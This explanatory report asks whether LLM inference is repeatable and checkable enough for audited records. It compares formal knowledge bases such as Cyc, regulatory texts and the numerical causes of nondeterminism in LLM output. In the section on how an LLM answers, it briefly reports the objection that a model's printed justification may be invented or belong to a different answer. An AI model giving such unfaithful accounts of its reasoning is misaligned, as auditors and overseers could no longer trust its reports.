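# Is natural-language inference by large language models predictable enough for audited and reproducible knowledge systems?

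## What formal knowledge bases guarantee and how language models infer

A knowledge base is a stored set of facts and rules from which a computer program derives conclusions. Companies have used knowledge bases since the 1980s, mostly for narrow jobs such as checking that the parts in a customer's order fit together. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that continues a given text with words likely to come next. Organisations now use LLMs to decide whether a statement follows from a set of documents, work that once called for a knowledge base.

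A simple knowledge base always draws the same conclusions from the same facts, and the program can print the steps. An LLM works directly on prose, where most organisations keep most of their knowledge, but it guarantees neither repeatable conclusions nor a record of the steps behind them. This difference matters most when someone, such as an inspector or auditor, has to show months later how a recorded decision was reached.

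### One derivation in full

Suppose a hospital's knowledge base contains three statements: any pump from a recalled lot must be quarantined; pump 7 is from lot 12; lot 12 is recalled. The first is a rule and the other two are facts. The inference engine, the program that applies rules to facts, looks for a pump and a lot that satisfy both conditions of the rule. It finds pump 7 and lot 12. The table below shows the derivation (the documents in the last column are invented).

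| Step | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every x and y: if fromLot(x, y) and recalled(y), then mustQuarantine(x) | The hospital's quarantine procedure |
| 2 | fromLot(pump7, lot12) | The goods-received record |
| 3 | recalled(lot12) | The manufacturer's recall notice |
| 4 | If fromLot(pump7, lot12) and recalled(lot12), then mustQuarantine(pump7) | Step 1, with x = pump7 and y = lot12 |
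| 5 | mustQuarantine(pump7) | Steps 2, 3 and 4 |

The last column gives the provenance of each step. Every line is either a stored statement supported by a document or the result of applying a fixed rule of logic to earlier lines. A reader can check the table without knowing anything about pumps. A short program can also check it, without relying on the program that found the derivation.

The notation does leave an assumption unstated. The English rule applies to "any pump", but step 1 doesn't specify pumps because its writer assumed that fromLot relates only pumps to lots. If the store also held syringes, the rule would quarantine those too.

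Suppose the manufacturer cancels the recall and a clerk deletes step 3. Step 5 loses its support. An engine that works out answers on demand will no longer produce that conclusion, but an engine that stored it has to find and remove everything that rested on the deleted fact. The knowledge base no longer yields "pump 7 must be quarantined", but it does not yield the opposite either, since there could be another reason for quarantine that nobody has entered. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a logic-programming system, s(CASP), that has separate notations for "there is no proof of p" and "p is provably false". Many databases merge the two and treat whatever they cannot derive as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. If the hospital labels its verdicts Satisfied, Not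 satisfied and Cannot determine, somebody has to decide whether a requirement that cannot be derived as met counts as Not satisfied or Cannot determine.

### Soundness, completeness and decidability

Logicians define entailment through truth: premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all the premises are true. Derivation is a different thing, the manipulation of symbols by fixed rules. Two properties connect them. A system is sound if everything it derives from some premises is entailed by them, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. With Γ for the premises, φ for a conclusion, ⊢ for "derives" and ⊨ for "entails":

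- Soundness: if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ.
- Completeness: if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ.

Entailment in a logic may also be decidable, which means that some procedure always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer, whatever the premises and conclusion.

The pump example has all three properties. There are finitely many pumps and lots, so an engine can add conclusions until no new ones appear, then stop. More expressive languages can lose some of these properties. Kurt Gödel showed around 1930 that first-order logic, which allows unrestricted use of "every" and "some", has sound and complete proof systems. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that it is undecidable. A search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but may run for ever if none does. Higher-order logic, which can also make general statements about properties and relations, has no complete proof system on its standard interpretation.

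Soundness guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. If the clerk typed lot 12 where the recall notice had lot 21, the derivation above is still valid, and the wrong pump goes into quarantine.

### How an LLM answers the same question

Give an LLM the three sentences and ask, "Must pump 7 be quarantined?" Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then runs a long calculation over those tokens, using billions of numbers fixed during training (its weights), and the result is a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

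p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over all tokens j

T is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. In an invented example with only three candidates, "Yes" has a score of 3, "No" has 1 and "Unclear" has 0.5. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 82%, 11% and 7%. The probability of "Yes" rises to about 98% at T = 0.5 and falls to about 60% at T = 2.

The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and users usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In the invented case, two sampled runs of the same model on the same question at T = 1 agree on their first word about 69% of the time. An early difference can change the rest of the answer, because each chosen token becomes part of the input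 for the next. Greedy decoding would give "Yes" each time if the scores stayed the same, but rounding and the batching of requests on a shared server can change them.

No part of this calculation is a stored rule that someone could look up or delete. An LLM can print a justification, even a table like the one above, but it also produces that text token by token. Tudor and colleagues object that such an explanation may belong to a different answer from the one given, or may be invented. The objection is fair, but it concerns only whether the printed steps caused the answer. A derivation's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. If the steps are precise enough for someone to check, they can support the conclusion even when they don't show how the model reached it.

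Withdrawing the recall also works differently, because the user has to remove the sentence from the input and ask again. Saved answers remain, with no link to the deleted sentence unless the surrounding software recorded one. If the model learned of the recall from its training data, no one can simply delete that information.

### Two senses of "follows"

Researchers study this kind of judgement as a task called natural-language inference. Given a text and a statement, the system has to decide whether the statement follows from the text, contradicts it or is left open by it. Researchers call the first verdict "entailment", but they use the word more loosely than logicians do. A text entails a statement in this sense if a typical reader, taking the text as true, would accept that the statement follows.

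The pump example shows how much the two senses can differ. Most readers would accept the statement "Nobody should use pump 7 on a patient," but it does not strictly follow from the three sentences. A formal system would need another rule about what quarantine involves, which readers supply without noticing. LLMs often produce the answer that such a reader would give, which is a large part of their appeal, but an auditor then has a conclusion that rests on an unwritten premise. One can easily construct harder cases. If the notice announces a recall of "some units in lot 12", strict entailment does not settle whether pump 7 is recalled, and two careful people might well label the case differently.

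### The case for explicit reasoning

The most developed argument that LLMs need to be paired with a formal system comes from Douglas Lenat, who spent almost forty years building the largest hand-written knowledge base in existence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general system should have, starting with explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more basic grounds each time, down to facts taken as given, with a known source for each piece of evidence and each rule of thumb. Lenat and Marcus concede that people seldom hold one another to this standard, but think it reasonable for science and for important decisions in medicine or finance. Their list also includes revising earlier conclusions when new information arrives and, in critical uses, telling anyone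 who received the old answer.

Their evidence against LLMs is mostly anecdotal and dated, such as an invented journal reference and a chatbot that could not tell whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. Their structural objection, which does not depend on those errors, is that even an accurate LLM answer lacks a line of reasoning in which every element has a known origin.

Lenat's own system, Cyc, supplies such a line of reasoning. It has tens of millions of assertions, written by hand in a formal language, CycL, and an engine that draws conclusions from them. One of Lenat and Marcus's worked examples asks whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Six general statements, including "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile", lead to the answer yes in a handful of steps. Each step is logically sound, but the premises hold only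 by default, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Longer arguments are less reliable. Lenat and Marcus mention arguments a hundred steps long; if each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 37% of the time. To reduce this problem, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers, for example, the more specific argument.

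Lenat and Marcus insist on a language about as expressive as English, because people constantly say things like "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to...", which simpler logics cannot represent. General reasoning in such a language is too slow to be practical, so Cyc's developers stored each assertion in several forms and wrote specialised reasoners for particular kinds of problem, 20 of them by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One keeps a table of what is located inside what, so that the engine can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following dozens of links. Lenat adds in a footnote that the team had switched off the general theorem prover, the reasoner of last resort, about ten years earlier, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

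That footnote matters because Cyc, the most ambitious knowledge base ever built, gave up completeness for speed. Cyc also interrupts reasoners that exceed their time budget, so whether it finds an argument may depend on how much time it has, and possibly on how fast the machine is. Tudor and colleagues object instead that Cyc is closed and needlessly complicated. They offer the open-source s(CASP), which has a small number of mechanisms, as a simpler way to provide the same sixteen capabilities. Formal systems vary, and only the more modest ones, such as the one containing the pump rule, provide the full set of guarantees.

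Lenat and Marcus propose a hybrid in which Cyc and an LLM would cooperate in five ways. Cyc would flag false statements from the LLM; Cyc would generate common-sense statements as training material; the LLM would translate English into CycL, so that the knowledge base could grow faster; Cyc would draw further conclusions from the LLM's output; and Cyc would supply explanations with sources. Cycorp, Lenat's company, had already used Cyc to look for explanations in a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis had found many noisy correlations between mutations and diseases, and Cyc searched for a causal chain that might account for each one. The chains often implied something else that researchers could check in the patient records, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level.

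Translation was the least reliable part. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3, an early LLM, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, the result looked nearly right but represented the date as the thing doing the touching. Later models translate far better, but this type of error is more serious than it looks, because a sound inference engine will draw valid conclusions from the wrong formula. The paper contains no measurements of the hybrid as a whole. It is a proposal, and one of the two people who made it ran the company that owned Cyc.

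### The case against building knowledge by hand

Cyc is also the main evidence for the other side. Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas to record the common knowledge that people don't bother to write down. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that nobody eats while asleep, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He expected that once Cyc held enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history drawn from archives, traces how the predicted dates for the project's progress kept moving. In 1990 the turning point was expected by 1995. In 2001 Lenat predicted 100 million assertions by 2007. In 2016, in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what remained to be entered belonged to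 particular fields. By Liu's count, the project had by then taken three decades, and it eventually reached about 30 million assertions after some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, without ever learning on its own. Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated the cost of a single axiom at $2 to $6.

Outsiders could rarely check what the money spent on Cyc had produced. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram recalls that Lenat promised him access to Cyc several times, but he never received it. Liu finds that the known commercial uses were ordinary expert systems, data integration and search.

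The one open examination was Project Halo, funded by Paul Allen's company Vulcan. Cycorp and two other teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, after which their systems faced 100 new questions of the kind set for American school-leavers. Most graders gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness, close to the average human result. UT Austin's *Project Halo* page, written by members of one of the teams, presents this as proof that people can build knowledge systems quickly and that such systems handle hard new questions well. But specialists had two weeks to translate the exam questions into formal language by hand. Some of Cyc's justifications also ran to more than 16 pages, and the chemists who marked them complained that trivial steps obscured the key principle, so a complete and correct derivation can still be of little use to its reader.

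Encoding cost about $10,000 a page. Xconomy's *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* reported in 2008 that the project had cut this to $100. An organisation with 5,000 pages of procedures would pay $50 million at the earlier rate and $500,000 at the later one, excluding revisions. Letters, incident reports and clinical notes arrive daily, and few organisations would pay even the lower price to formalise them.

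Wolfram's objection goes deeper than cost. LLMs seem to have picked up a good deal of logic and common sense from patterns in text, with no logic built in, and he takes this as a strong sign that common-sense reasoning does not need an explicit logical structure underneath. He suspects that an LLM could now generate a great many of Cyc's statements. He also allows that LLMs may be much less efficient than a symbolic system and perhaps less reliable, which for an audited record is the very point at issue. (Wolfram has a stake too: he sells a computational language that he regards as a better foundation than logic.)

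The history of Cyc is strong evidence against trying to write down all of common sense by hand, but much weaker evidence against a hospital writing forty rules about pumps. Liu's figures weakly support this distinction. The cost per assertion fell from about $5 to about $0.70 after 2015, possibly because Cycorp had turned to business rules that its customers had already put in writing. Organisations can afford formal guarantees where rules are few and stable. Everything else they know is harder to formalise, and people use LLMs for that.

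### Five properties, and correctness

A simple formal system provides several assurances that are easily grouped together as "reliability", but LLM inference can provide some without the others. Repeatability means that the same request gives the same answer each time it is run under the same conditions. Stability under rewording means that rephrasing a request without changing its meaning does not change the answer. Logical consistency means that a set of answers contains no contradictions and respects rules such as negation. A checkable derivation is a series of steps, with sources, that another person or a program can verify. Persistence over time means that the same request can be run again next year with the same result, unless a change in the facts explains the difference.

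None of these is correctness, and each is compatible with a wrong answer about pump 7.

| Property | What it asks of the pump answer | How the answer can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Ten identical requests give ten identical answers | The system answers "No" to everything |
| Stability under rewording | "Must pump 7 be quarantined?" and "Does pump 7 have to go into quarantine?" get the same answer | The system misreads both wordings in the same way |
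| Logical consistency | The system does not accept all three statements and then clear the pump for use | It holds throughout that nobody recalled lot 12 |
| Checkable derivation | Each step cites a stored statement or a rule of logic | The clerk entered the wrong lot number |
| Persistence over time | Next year's rerun matches this year's record | A frozen model preserves an old mistake |

A less repeatable system can also be more accurate. A model that correctly answers "Yes" about pump 7 in nine runs out of ten is right far more often than a program that always prints "No", even though the program's output never changes.

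## What rules and guidance ask of an audited record

Regulators and auditors set conditions on how organisations record decisions, and people in regulated industries often assume these conditions require identical outputs. For example, GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft*, a trade site's guide to planned European rules for medicine factories, describes reproducibility as one of the field's "fundamental regulatory requirements".

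The rules contain three separate requirements. An organisation may have to keep the record, which means storing the verdict on pump 7 with its date and the name of whoever approved it. It may have to make the record checkable, so that someone who took no part in the decision can see the evidence and judge whether it supports the verdict. It may have to regenerate the record, which means running the system again on the same inputs and getting the same verdict. An LLM's answer and the passages it quotes can be stored and checked even if the model would never produce that answer again.

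### Medical devices

21 CFR Part 11 is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation on electronic records and signatures. Section 11.10(a) requires companies to validate their record systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance", the phrase that people quote most often, and for the ability to detect invalid or altered records. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) sets out the wording of the regulation and several related texts.

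The word "intended" matters because the company itself defines the intended use. Suppose a manufacturer specifies that an LLM will propose labels for an expert to check and that at least 95% of them must be right. A system that meets this target every month performs consistently as intended, even if its wording changes from run to run. If the manufacturer had required identical labels on every run, the same system would fail.

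Part 11 is binding, but it covers only records that other FDA rules require, and the FDA has used discretion in enforcing it since 2003. In the work Suzuki describes, the required record is the expert's judgement, and the model's draft is supporting material.

ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical device companies, has a similar rule. Subclause 4.1.6 requires a company to validate the software in its quality system for its intended use, and to revalidate it when it changes. ISO standards are voluntary, but the FDA wrote this one into its regulations, effective 2 February 2026, so it now binds manufacturers who sell in the United States. FDA guidance issued the following day recommends scaling the validation effort to the risk.

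Repeatability starts to matter when a manufacturer has a duty to revalidate a system after a change. Suzuki argues that if the system's output varies anyway, a different label after an update could come from the update or from ordinary variation. Suppose any two runs over 1,000 records disagree on about 50 labels, and after an update the new run disagrees with the old one on 70. The update probably affected some records, but the manufacturer would have to run each record many times to find out which. With a deterministic system, a single rerun would identify them.

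Two FDA discussion papers address identical outputs more directly, though neither has legal force. The 2019 paper, on changes to machine-learning software in devices, distinguishes algorithms that keep learning in use from "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input. An LLM with frozen weights and random sampling fits neither category, because it no longer learns but does not always give the same result. The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI devices lists reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate, as does a September 2026 draft from the Japanese regulator, PMDA. Evaluating reproducibility means measuring it, which leaves room for a device whose outputs vary by a known and tolerable amount.

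European device law is more explicit about checking. It requires notified bodies, which certify devices for the EU market, to document their assessments so that the conclusions can serve as "objective evidence" for people who were not involved. A verdict recorded without reasons would fail this requirement even if the system gave the same verdict every time.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and its relevant duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a degree of traceability that suits their purpose. The logs record what happened, but this duty does not require anyone to be able to reproduce it.

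The claim that the Act demands consistency comes from the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This requirement therefore applies to the level of performance. A system that labels 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly in January, and a different 950 in June, has been consistently accurate.

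One could reasonably object to this reading because Annex IV of the Act requires providers to document accuracy for specific persons or groups as well as overall, and a steady average can hide the fact that one person's verdict changes with every run. Such changes could also be called a lack of robustness. The limit on them would come from the technical standards that are meant to turn Article 15 into tests, and those standards are late.

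Their lateness is one reason the EU gave for postponing the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, keeps the sentence about consistent performance but postpones its application, originally set for 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027. AI embedded in regulated products, including many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

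These duties may never apply to many record-checking systems. Under a recital in the amending regulation, AI does not serve a safety function if it only assists users or handles aspects of quality control unrelated to safety. An LLM that drafts labels for a quality department could well fit that description. Suzuki cites the Act only by analogy.

### Draft Annex 22 on medicine factories

The strongest support for the common claim is a draft of a new annex to the guidelines for good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it from July to October 2025. The guidelines are not legislation, but inspectors judge factories by them, so a final annex would have considerable influence.

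PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that have stopped learning and that have "a deterministic output", defined as identical outputs for identical inputs. On that basis, it excludes LLMs, which "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical uses, qualified staff must be responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

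That conclusion doesn't quite follow. An LLM with frozen weights no longer learns, and Suzuki ran one that returned byte-identical output as long as the configuration stayed fixed. That model would meet both conditions, but the exclusion would still apply because it covers LLMs by name.

The drafters could defend the exclusion on other grounds. During testing, a company must record which features of the input contributed to each classification, and someone must review whether those features were appropriate. Where applicable, the company must also log a confidence score for each result, and it should consider labelling very uncertain cases "undecided". These provisions suit a model that inspects photographs of tablets, but it is much less clear how a company could meet them with an LLM that processes a forty-page report. Quoted passages would help a reviewer.

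Most of the draft concerns keeping records and checking the model's performance. A company must retain its test data and test documentation, set pass marks before testing begins, and show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. Before using the model, the company must place it under change control, a procedure for documenting and assessing every alteration, and must justify any decision not to retest after a change. That would be difficult with a hosted model that its provider can alter without notice. Even the condition that the model be deterministic does not guarantee that earlier results can be reproduced, because a company could replace one deterministic model with another and retest it properly, yet no longer be able to reproduce every result from the first.

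The draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's performance and keep records of the reviews. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari describes how such review can fail. A client used an AI tool to grade the seriousness of departures from procedure. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. When words such as "sterile" were absent, the tool graded events low or medium, including some that deserved a high grade. The quality team approved each grade because it looked plausible, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results.

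The final text had not been published by 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's column came out. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received about 1,300 comments. In February it expected to finish by the end of the year, but in the minutes of a June meeting, the EMA (2026) expected publication in early 2027.

The delay matters because the determinism condition is in doubt. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. The organisers asked experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models and how reliably guardrails (automatic checks on a model's inputs and outputs) can catch invented data. They also asked whether some critical decisions should remain closed to AI regardless of safeguards, and how a manufacturer could preserve independent audit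 when its AI runs in someone else's cloud. The drafting group reviewed the answers in a closed session on the second day.

A month earlier, the manufacturing-quality specialist Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the group's main task was to decide whether to classify models by their impact rather than by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. Suzuki, citing the October 2026 workshop report, adds that the group has discussed allowing generative models under a risk-based strategy. The final annex may therefore drop the one condition that comes close to supporting the claim.

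### Financial audit

Auditors of company accounts can gather evidence by re-performance, which sounds like regeneration. International Standard on Auditing 500 lists it alongside inspection, observation, inquiry and other methods. The auditor independently repeats a procedure or control that the company originally performed, such as matching an invoice to an order, and checks whether the result agrees with the record.

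In re-performance, the auditor repeats the procedure, with or without the company's software. If an LLM classified a contract as meeting a condition, the auditor can read the contract and decide independently. This is a stronger test than rerunning the model because it can expose a mistake that the model makes every time. But it is slower, and two competent people may disagree about what a contract implies.

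Rerunning the model takes less work, and an auditor who does so will want it to give the same labels. Suppose two runs disagree on a label 10% of the time and the auditor reruns 25 records. The chance that all 25 match is about 7% (0.9 to the power of 25). The auditor will very likely find a mismatch and will then have to work out whether the company failed to apply its control or the model's output varied between runs.

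Re-performance is optional under the standard, so auditors can avoid the problem by choosing another procedure. A companion standard, ISA 230, requires auditors to keep a file clear enough that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand the work and its conclusions. These standards bind auditors in countries that have adopted them, and they cover the auditor's evidence rather than the design of the client's software.

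### Bank models

For fifteen years, American banks managed the risks of their models under a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

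A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It would therefore not cover a bank's use of either an LLM or a knowledge base like the hospital's to check loan files. The bank's general risk controls would apply to both. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the regulators' request for information on generative AI as planned.

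Under the guidance, validators examine the design and assumptions of the models it covers, compare their outputs with what later happened, and monitor them in use. SR 26-2 is weaker on documentation than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which called for enough detail that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked. SR 26-2 says only that adequate documentation helps with continuity and fixing problems.

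### Do any of these texts require identical outputs?

The table sorts the texts by what they demand and by their force in late 2026.

| Text | Legal force | Keep | Check | Regenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 11.10(a) | Binding, enforced with discretion | Reliable electronic records | Detectable alterations | No |
| ISO 13485, 4.1.6 | Binding in the US since February 2026 | Validation records | Validation for intended use | No |
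| FDA paper, 2019 | None | – | – | Same result, as the definition of "locked" |
| FDA paper, 2026 | None | – | Evaluation of the device | Repeated runs, as a property to evaluate |
| EU device regulations | Binding | Technical documentation | Evidence that outsiders can assess | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 15 | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs | Traceability and declared accuracy | No |
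| PIC/S draft Annex 22 | Consultation draft | Test data and results | Features behind each decision | Identical outputs, as a condition of scope |
| Auditing standards | Binding on auditors where adopted | The audit file | A file that an outside auditor can follow | Re-performance, as one option |
| Federal Reserve SR 26-2 | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI | Model documentation | Validation and monitoring | No |

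None of the binding texts requires a company to regenerate an LLM's output. Suzuki agrees, calling byte-level reproducibility "not a regulatory requirement", although his company sells a system that provides it and he therefore had a commercial reason to claim the opposite. He argues for it on engineering grounds, saying that it lets auditors directly test a stored result and lets a company see exactly which assessments a change has affected.

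If a company promises identical labels in its validation plan, an inspector can still hold it to that. The company would also need to decide how long the promise lasts. EU device manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years, or fifteen for implants, and Suzuki expects the processors needed to reproduce the labels to disappear from the market sooner than that. Once those processors are gone, auditors would have only the stored record and whatever evidence the company had kept with it.

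## Why the same request can produce different text

Text often varies between identical requests even when the user sets the temperature to 0 to request greedy decoding, and so can reasonably expect the same text every time. Most of this variation starts as rounding error in the model's scores for possible next tokens. Engineers now understand the cause well enough to remove it, but every method slows generation or works only under narrow conditions.

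### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the engineer Horace He shows what this does to addition:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Writing 1e20 + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, but the usual format holds about 16. The computer therefore rounds the first bracket back to 1e20, and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

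LLMs usually run with much lower precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, holds between two and three significant digits, compared with about seven for the 32-bit format FP32. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is too small to count and the total stays at 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result. (The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

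### From a rounding error to a different text

An LLM performs billions of additions for every token, but rounding errors usually don't change which token is chosen because one is much more probable than the rest. They can change the choice when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs of the same question that diverged at a single word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have".

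The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a difference of only about 0.125 between the two scores. That is the smallest difference BF16 can represent between numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step could have made scores of that size equal.

Once a word differs, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then ran them again on a server handling about six requests a second. The first few hundred tokens were typically the same in both runs, and some outputs matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most pairs of outputs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

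In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined how token probabilities varied when they ran exam questions 50 times alongside other questions, on four models and four types of processor. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 shifted most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, so the difference comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. At temperature 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. A change of 0.1 in the score therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but one of 99% by only about 0.1 percentage points.

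Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run might therefore be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is. With little extra computation, an audited system could record the probability of each label and ask a person to review cases where the top two probabilities are close. This would work best where the model gives the label straight away. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a near-tie between words early in the reasoning can lead two runs to different labels. Each run may then give its own label a probability close to 100%, so the recorded probabilities would not reveal the near-tie.

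### Server load, not thread timing

LLMs mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a calculation among many cores. A popular explanation for varying output is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation too, attributing the order of addition to "thread scheduling".

He agrees that the differences originate in rounding but disputes the role of timing. He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, even though the cores worked in parallel and rounded as they went. Some GPU programs add results in the order they arrive, but the calculation that turns a text into token scores normally contains no such step. Programmers have generally fixed the order in which partial sums are combined, which they can do with almost no loss of speed.

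The same request can produce different text because the server may process it in a batch of a different size. A server batches requests that arrive at about the same time because a GPU is inefficient when it handles one at a time. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service. The GPU's small programs, called kernels, divide up their additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same results, but a user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others.

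He's remedy is batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Ordinary kernels lack this property in three operations, all of which add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, using the average of their squares. When there are many tokens, each core can add up one whole token's numbers in order. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits one token's numbers among several cores and then combines the partial sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change with four numbers: one core computes a + b + c + d in order, whereas two cores compute (a + b) + (c + d).

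Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time, has the same problem. The kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. A small batch doesn't yield enough tiles for every core, so the kernel splits the sums within each tile. It may also switch to different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order.

Attention is the operation in which the model uses earlier tokens to process the current one. It adds across the earlier text as well as within each token, so its result can also depend on how the software divides that text. He gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already processed and saved and 48 new ones. Processing the two sets separately takes three blocks for the saved tokens and two for the new ones, while processing all 128 together takes four, so the additions are grouped differently.

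The solution is to use the same method at every batch size, even when another would be faster. For attention, He fixes the length of the pieces that the text is split into, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

### The test with 1,000 completions

He then tested the explanation by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched at most 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other eight had "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

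Changing only the kernels removed all of the variation, which is strong evidence for He's account. However, the test covered only one prompt on one set-up. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City.

The fix slowed the server down. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after Horace He improved its attention kernel. He had made little effort to optimize for speed and reported a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication. Gond and colleagues tested the same matrix kernels on their own hardware and found them 63% slower than the standard ones at peak speed.

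### Precision, GPU type and reasoning models

Batch-invariant kernels deal with changes in load on one machine. Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four small open models with greedy decoding in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

The largest effect was on a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16. The best and worst scores must therefore have been at least 17 points apart, or more than five problems. The length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, neither the score nor the answer length varied.

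Models that answered without long reasoning varied much less, by about 2 points on the same problems. Output length is probably part of the reason. Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and stopped the others at 2,048, so the reasoning models had many more chances to reach a near-tie.

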